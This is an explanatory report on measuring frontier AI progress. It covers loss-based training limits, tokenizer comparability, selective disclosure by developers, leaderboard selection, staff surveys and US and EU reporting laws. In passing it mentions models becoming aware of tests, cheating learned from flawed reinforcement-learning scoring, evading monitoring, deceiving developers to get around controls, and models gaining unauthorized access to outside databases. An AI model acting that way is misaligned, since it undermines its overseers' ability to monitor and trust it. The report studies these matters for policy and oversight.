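Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Losses would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to that range at the recent pace, or about three years at the earlier pace.

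The bend may have appeared because AI has started to speed up the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power kept growing. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, the gains from two years of human research appeared all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of around March 2026 in a similar way. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but treats it as the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

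Two of the data points support gw's account. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had already reached 0.876, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same. So the first part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI back to an earlier level. The later part, to below 0.8, is new progress, and gw's account can explain it only if the company had a lot of unused ideas and computing power.

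Part of the bend might also be a measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry, though Mowshowitz doubts that he is right. OpenAI admits that its held-out text is small, and all of it is code from one company. If OpenAI's newer models trained on more code of a similar kind, they would predict the held-out text better without having improved as much at anything else.

METR discussed what further data would help interpret the bend. Knowing how much compute went into each model and when its pretraining finished would help test gw's explanation. If compute jumped when the loss fell, it would explain most of the bend, with little contribution from AI researchers. Losses on other kinds of text, such as books or scientific papers, would show whether the improvement was general.

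OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Well within that period, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5. A monitor who had watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents the loss series as evidence that pretraining has not hit a plateau, which is true of 2026.

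No one knows what a given loss means in practice, either. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor could not reach zero, and the lowest possible value is unknown. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 closes nearly half of the remaining gap if that value is 0.6, but less than a quarter if it is 0.3. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

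### Comparing one company with another

Loss per token is unsuitable for limits that apply to several companies because it doesn't mean the same thing at each of them. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers split text more finely than others, which changes the number of tokens over which the loss is averaged.

If two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, they give the whole text the same probability. The sum of −log p is then the same for both, say 200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

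| | Tokens in the text | Total | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 200 nats | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 300 | 200 nats | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Model B looks much better only because its total loss is spread over more tokens. If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 per token, Model B would have passed that limit and Model A would have been well short of it.

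Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach a limit on loss per token sooner. Several OpenAI employees replied that OpenAI's article was not a detailed proposal and that adjusting for this difference was easy.

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens is an easy way to remove the tokenizer's effect, because the length of a text in bytes is the same for everyone. It also prevents a company from making its model look weaker by switching to a coarser tokenizer. For example, if a model's total loss on a text is 200, a tokenizer that splits the text into only 200 tokens would raise the loss per token to 1.00 without making the model any weaker.

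OpenAI may need the same correction within its own series. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures don't account for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer needs 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would have been about 0.877 with the old tokenizer. That shift is larger than a year's progress on METR's early trend, so some of the flatness after GPT-4 could come from the tokenizer change. The GPT-4o change would not explain the bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

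Measuring loss per byte does not make results comparable if each company uses its own test text. Anthropic and OpenAI both measured loss on their own code, and some code is more predictable than other code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that Anthropic therefore considers the slopes directly comparable, but not the values. Comparing slopes can still mislead when loss is measured per token. If each model in the table improved until its total loss on the text fell to 180 nats, Model A's loss per token would fall by 0.08 and Model B's by 0.067, though both had improved by 10%. Percentage changes avoid that distortion, but not the one caused by using different texts.

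The rest of the fix is to measure loss on a shared text that no company has trained on. Any text favors models whose training data resemble it, so it has to be chosen carefully. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the training methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. They used ten simple benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better models. Their experiments were small, but if the same is true at frontier labs, most progress in pretraining comes from changes in data, which also make losses hard to compare. A mixture of code, prose and scientific text would reduce the problem, and a third party could keep the text secret so that nobody trains on it.

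### A limit based on loss

Pachocki's proposed common limits are meant to hold development back while oversight catches up. He points out that current methods of auditing models for alignment are likely to get worse as models improve, and that models are becoming more aware of when they are being tested. His example of what companies would have to achieve before passing the first limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits would follow.

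Kaplan's December 4 reply raises three objections. The most basic is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and oaoage gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
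| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through both o1 and o3, which were more capable. Anthropic has seen a similar mismatch between loss and capability in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) singles out GPT-4o and o3, which had almost equal losses but scored 22 points apart.

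AECI is Anthropic's own index, so outsiders have to take these scores partly on trust. The pattern is still believable, because o1 and o3 are reasoning models and Epoch AI found a similar break using its public data. Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea, and he mentions "other measurements" in his proposal without specifying them.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress by studying open-weight reasoning models, whose loss and capabilities outsiders can measure. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. If it carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could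 at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not confident that it does, especially once a cap is in force, because companies would then put all their effort into the methods that the cap leaves open.

Kaplan also objects that a company could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice. It could change the training process in ways that make the loss worse but leave the model just as capable, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, explains. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that does without the letter Z. If the model always gave Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because −log p grows without bound as p approaches zero. The company could then claim to be nowhere near the limit. Anyone who looked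 would catch that trick, but subtler ones might go unnoticed. In some cases it may be unclear what counts as a trick, because a company might have honest reasons to train on something other than predicting the next token, and the loss would get worse as a side effect.

Without a limit on loss, companies want to report low losses because they can boast about them. A limit would give them a reason to report higher ones, so the losses published so far are probably more trustworthy than those reported under a limit would be. Davidmanheim thinks loss would still be harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately worsened its score on a particular text.

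Kaplan's last objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that can't improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. This training uses environments, or sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and flawed scoring can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of these environments. According to 凤凰网, the company says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

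Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, support Pachocki's proposal even though they accept that a limit on loss is incomplete. They think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could already turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. But in their view this is a reason to add more limits later, not to reject the first one, unless adopting it would crowd out something better. They expect that a third party could put together a shared test text fairly easily, and they note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company had crossed the limit.

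Larsen and colleagues worry most about research that companies would do but not use. Under a limit on loss, a company could keep discovering better training methods. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities could jump to roughly where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would like to limit progress in training methods as well. They still favor the simpler limit on loss alone, because a temporary delay provides time and the jump might never happen if the limits last or companies relax them slowly.

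Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss and adding three other measures: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, and a company that made its loss look worse would also have to make its other results look worse without anyone noticing. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

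Outsiders could partly check the capability score once a model is on sale. The acceleration of research is much harder to establish, even with access. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain how to interpret it.

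## How an accurate self-report can still mislead

A developer can mislead readers even if every figure it publishes is accurate. Whether readers overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities depends on what the developer stands to gain.

High scores help a company sell its model, raise money and hire, but a company may prefer low scores when a model is close to a safety threshold, because crossing it can oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. It can get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer attempts, weaker tools or a carelessly written prompt. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety tests by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic fail to draw out everything their models can do, and that the companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how large the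 error is.

A company can also choose which of several similar-sounding quantities to report. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included the staff poll in which the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. It also stated that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explains that these gains differ because progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' output. Under one formula that Kwa cites, progress speeds up by the gain in labor raised to the power 0.55, so making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.8. A fourfold gain would speed it up by a factor of 2.1, which is more than the company reported, so if the formula is roughly right, the staff in the poll overestimated their gain.

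### When silence is bad news

In theory, a company should gain nothing by withholding results, because outsiders would assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed this for a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. Applied to test scores, the argument has five premises:

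1. The company has the result, and outsiders know that it does.
2. Whatever the company publishes is true, because outsiders can check it.
3. Publishing costs the company nothing.
4. The company wants to look as capable as possible, and outsiders know this.
5. Outsiders keep this motive in mind when a result is missing.

Suppose 100 companies have run the same test, and their scores are split evenly among 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If nobody published, outsiders would assume the average, 60, so the companies with 80 or 100 would publish. The average among the silent companies would fall to 40, and the companies with 60 would publish too. The average would then be 30, so the companies with 40 would follow. Only the companies with 20 would stay silent, and outsiders would correctly read silence as a score of 20. Economists call this unraveling. Grossman's example is a seller whose boxes hold anywhere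 from zero to 100 apples. If the seller guarantees only that a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six.

Milgrom pointed out that this requires buyers to be able to verify both the facts they hear and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers might withhold information that would not help a competitor. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any.

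To see the effect, suppose that 25 of the 100 companies never ran the test and can't prove it. The other 75 split evenly, with 15 at each score. Outsiders would expect an untested model to score 60, the average. Now the companies with 20 or 40 can hide among the untested ones. The average for all silent companies is

(25 × 60 + 15 × 20 + 15 × 40) / 55 = 43.6

A company with a score of 40 does slightly better by staying silent, and a company with 60 does better by publishing, so the unraveling stops and thirty companies keep their poor results hidden. The 25 with nothing to hide also suffer, because outsiders rate them 16 points too low.

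When more companies have no results, the others can hide higher scores. Smith gives the general equation in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a quarter of companies have no result, the others can hide any score below 33. If half have no result, they can hide any score below 41. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that the same failure recurs in several later models, whenever outsiders don't know how much evidence a company has and the company can't prove that it has none.

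Frontier AI is much closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran, on which version of a model, or how many times. A developer could restore some of the pressure to disclose by filing a list of its tests before running them. Outsiders could then treat an unreported result from a listed test as bad news.

Other premises fail too. Publishing can harm a company, for instance by helping a rival. In Smith's version of this case, if the harm is equivalent to losing ten points, every score below 20 stays hidden even when outsiders know that the company has a score. A developer also doesn't always want to look as capable as possible. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke someone else to act against the company, and in some outcomes the company publishes only middling results. A developer that wants to impress customers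 without alarming regulators is in a similar position. If its report omits a score, outsiders can't tell whether that score was embarrassingly low or worryingly high.

### The best of 27 versions

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This assumption protects buyers only if they know that other results exist. In early 2025, many people who followed the best-known AI leaderboard did not know that other results existed.

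Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, rates models by showing users answers from two anonymous models and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from about two million of these comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models. A company could see the ratings of all its versions and make only one public.

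This raises the published rating even if the versions are equally good, because each rating contains some luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single version has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.977^27, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one version gets a rating that looks exceptional. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 2.0 standard deviations too high.

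| Equally good versions tested | Average error of the best, in standard deviations | In points, if one standard deviation is 11 points | In points, if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model as if they were different. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11.

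Arena replied that the two margins overlap, so the ratings don't really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the higher rating benefits from this noise. Arena had a stronger objection to the study's simulations, which depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. Singh and colleagues also describe the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena estimated that the gain would be 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes came in. The 11-point figure matches the last row of the table if the standard deviation is 5 points.

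Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said any developer could test privately, under rules it had published in March 2024. It had evaluated nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, which employs many of the study's authors.

New votes remove the luck, as Arena argues, but not a real advantage in pleasing Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may again be luck. But a company that uses such ratings to choose among variants that really differ will end up with the one voters like best, and its rating will overstate how good it is at everything else. Most self-reported scores aren't even corrected for luck, because a company usually measures a score for a system card once and no new data come in afterward.

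The platform changed some of its rules within weeks. If a developer tested more than ten models privately at the same time, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) treats the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. From July 2025 the platform also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could recompute it. Singh and colleagues had wanted more, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and a ban on withholding scores. The May 2025 policy still allowed developers to test many versions and receive the ratings privately.

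### Asking the staff

Selection can also distort a survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the ceiling on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

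The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Employees who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as those who thought it was 49%. METR considered this a significant problem and suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

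It rated other faults as minor. Sixteen people is a small sample. Employees also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a stricter safety level, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see." Both could have biased people toward reassuring answers.

Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Still, if employees can misread a question in either direction, checking only the worrying answers will make the final result too reassuring. METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had counted that person as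 a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this in a revised version.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. The second kind of evidence is unavailable before a model is released.

METR also doubted the survey because of its own experiment. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed the tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%).

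The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time a task took by 18% among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% among the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thinks the real gains were probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed programmers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

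Because the experiment has run into problems, researchers are relying on surveys again. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work in the spring of 2026. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might make an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project.

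Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial's result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers before individual employees.

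### What LIBOR's successors changed

These surveys all ask about something that never happened, such as how long last month's work would have taken without AI. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, had the same weakness. This benchmark helped set the interest on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of large banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. A bank did not need to have borrowed at the rate it gave, and for many loan periods there were hardly any real loans to base an estimate on.

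Traders at the banks stood to gain from a slightly higher or lower rate, depending on their positions, and asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's estimates to adjust them. During the financial crisis, some managers wanted low estimates because a high one would have suggested that their bank was in trouble. In June 2012, US and UK authorities fined Barclays about $450 million over both practices. Other banks later paid large penalties.

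Dropping the extreme estimates didn't prevent this. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, the administrator discards its estimate, but another bank's 3.04% moves into the middle group and the average falls to 3.075%. On a three-month contract covering $10 billion, that difference is worth $250,000.

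The panel for dollar LIBOR ended in June 2023. Its main replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), comes from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from a market with well over a trillion dollars of lending a day. Britain replaced sterling LIBOR with SONIA, which the Bank of England calculates from actual overnight loans. To shift such a rate, a bank would have to make a great many real loans at bad prices, and the other party to each loan would have its own record.

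When regulators replaced LIBOR with SOFR, they accepted a somewhat different quantity in exchange for being able to verify it. LIBOR covered periods of up to a year and reflected the risk that a bank might fail, while SOFR is an overnight rate on loans with very safe collateral.

### Which AI measures could rest on logs

Some questions about AI development have answers in records that a company already keeps. Others will always need judgment.

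| Question | Records that would help | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| When did staff first use a model? | Access logs | What counts as a new model |
| Which tests did the company run, and how often? | Logs of test runs | Which tests matter |
| How much computing power do AI agents use? | Data center job records | How to classify mixed jobs |
| How many code changes did a person review? | Code review records | How careful the review was |
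| How much code do people merge? | Version history | How useful the code is |
| How much faster is research because of AI? | None directly | What would have happened without AI |

Kwa tried to get from the amount of code to the speed of research, starting with the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge per day. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, and the gain is

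U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers become 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing but code. Kwa found that this hardly changes with assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. The time share matters much more. If coding took 30% of researchers' time, the gain would be 1.9, and if it took 70%, the gain would be 4.3. Kwa used 50% because it was about the median of what people considered reasonable, so one of the two inputs is still an opinion.

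A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's programmers now write 1.83 times as many lines for the same task, the real increase is only 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate then falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Kwa's overall best guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

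Even with detailed logs of work done with AI, researchers have to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven employees' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate that AI made the tasks in those sessions between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long the code changes in a public OpenAI project would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. METR and Epoch AI both treat their results as upper limits, since people would have chosen different work without AI.

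To be useful, a record must also be expensive to fake. A bank that wants to move SOFR has to lose money, but a company can have an AI agent write another million lines of code for very little. Computing power is harder to fake because a company has to pay for it, and its chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies keep their own records.

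## What developers must report by law

California and New York require safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports, but no American law yet requires a developer to file records of its computing power. The European Union also requires technical details, including the computing power used in training, but developers supply much of this only when officials ask.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and then convened a group of experts to draft a new policy, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law firm ZwillGen lists several requirements that were dropped before SB 53 passed, including annual third-party audits and a 72-hour deadline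 for reporting incidents.

New York restored the 72-hour deadline in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which otherwise copies much of California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (law firm Davis Polk, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

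### Which developers and models the laws cover

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large" one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions.

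Large developers have most of the duties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but under both acts only large developers can be fined for missing or false reports.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is already a poor guide to capability. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing power to train. If Kaplan's count includes every stage of training, as the state laws do, those models are not legally frontier models, and these acts do not require Anthropic to publish a report on each one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, recommends in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that a federal regulator review any such threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. California's Department of Technology must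 recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

The EU's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. These have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A code of practice from July 2025 spells out the duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the models that pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

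| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Regular filings | Summary of risk assessments of internal use, every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Same summary, every three months or on a schedule the office accepts; statement of ownership and contacts, every two years | Full safety framework; report on each model at release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable, with exceptions |
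| Public | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce the risks |
| Redactions | Allowed in public documents for trade secrets, security and public safety | Same | Allowed in public summaries; the AI Office gets the full text |
| Required outside check | None | None | External evaluators, with exceptions (code only) |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code only) |
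| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How little the state laws require about capability

The documents that California and New York require contain little information about how capable the best models are or how fast they are improving. When a developer releases a model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

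Those results are the only capability information that the state laws require, and they cover a narrow range. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Speeding up AI research is not one of the criteria. The laws don't name any tests or prescribe a format for results, so one company can publish a score while another writes that its model "did not reach our threshold". Developers don't have to publish a time horizon, a capability index, a pretraining loss or the share of their research that AI performs.

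Most of the duties concern procedures. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. New York's version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is slightly stricter than California's because the developer must describe these things "in detail". The developer must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

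The developer must also follow its framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the developer writes the framework, and a vague one is easier to follow. ARI therefore wants the government to set minimum standards. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues instead in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

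Incident reports are the other main duty, and the bar for them is high. The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
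- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can count before anyone is harmed. The public will see anonymized totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

The EU asks for more information about the models themselves. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the computing threshold. It must also keep records of the computing power and time used in training, along with evaluation results, and provide them on request. Under the code, its report to the AI Office also describes the model's capabilities and certain research advances, such as a new way to improve models by scaling them up. The AI Office could therefore follow capabilities fairly closely, although the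 public would see only summaries.

### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or testing. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

In the meantime, the state receives a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This wording gives the developer a lot of discretion, because the developer's own framework determines which assessments it carries out and when. In California the developer can also replace the three-month interval with any "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing, whereas in New York the office has to agree.

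The hypothetical company from the first section gave its staff a new model on March 1 and released it on July 1. Under California's law, the company might have sent the state a summary by the end of May saying that the model posed no catastrophic risk, and it would have published a report on July 1. It would not have had to include the three large gains it kept to itself in either document.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the EU's code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. Their proposed list includes how an internal model relates to the models on sale, how it scores on a few public tests of research skill, and what share of the company's internal AI use runs on such models, averaged over the month before publication.

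The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market and exempts research and testing before release. In most cases, it also doesn't cover purely internal use if the model isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission can receive the notification about computing power before release, so it may know that a large model exists. Under the code, the model report must describe the model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This would be valuable evidence about automated research, but the company owes the report only once it puts the model on the market, which it may never do with some internal models.

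### Who checks, and what a false statement costs

Neither state law requires an outsider to check anything. A developer must disclose how much third-party evaluators took part in its assessments, but it could report that none did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a date that gave the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law does not include the audit requirement.

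ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's law forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. New York's act has no such provisions. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of their public documents for five years, which would help an investigator, but nobody is responsible for routinely comparing them with the published ones.

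New York has put more effort into administration. From January 1, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about models. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, can owe $1,000 a day. Developers also pay the running costs of a new state office. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The office could matter more than the unit for monitoring in the long run, because it may consider additional reporting requirements. It might be able to ask for capability data without a new law, though a developer could dispute how far that power extends.

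The European AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model for these evaluations, including its source code.

Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. Inflating a mathematics score would usually not break this rule, but publishing only the reassuring results of a weapons-related test might, because a selective account can be misleading. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

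The state fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is less than an hour's revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $300 million. It applies both to breaches of the duties and to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests. Bad publicity, or a court order to produce documents, may worry a developer in California more than the fine.

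### A year of SB 53

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues), a study of how to put SB 53 and similar laws into practice. *Trust but Verify* notes that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become real. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

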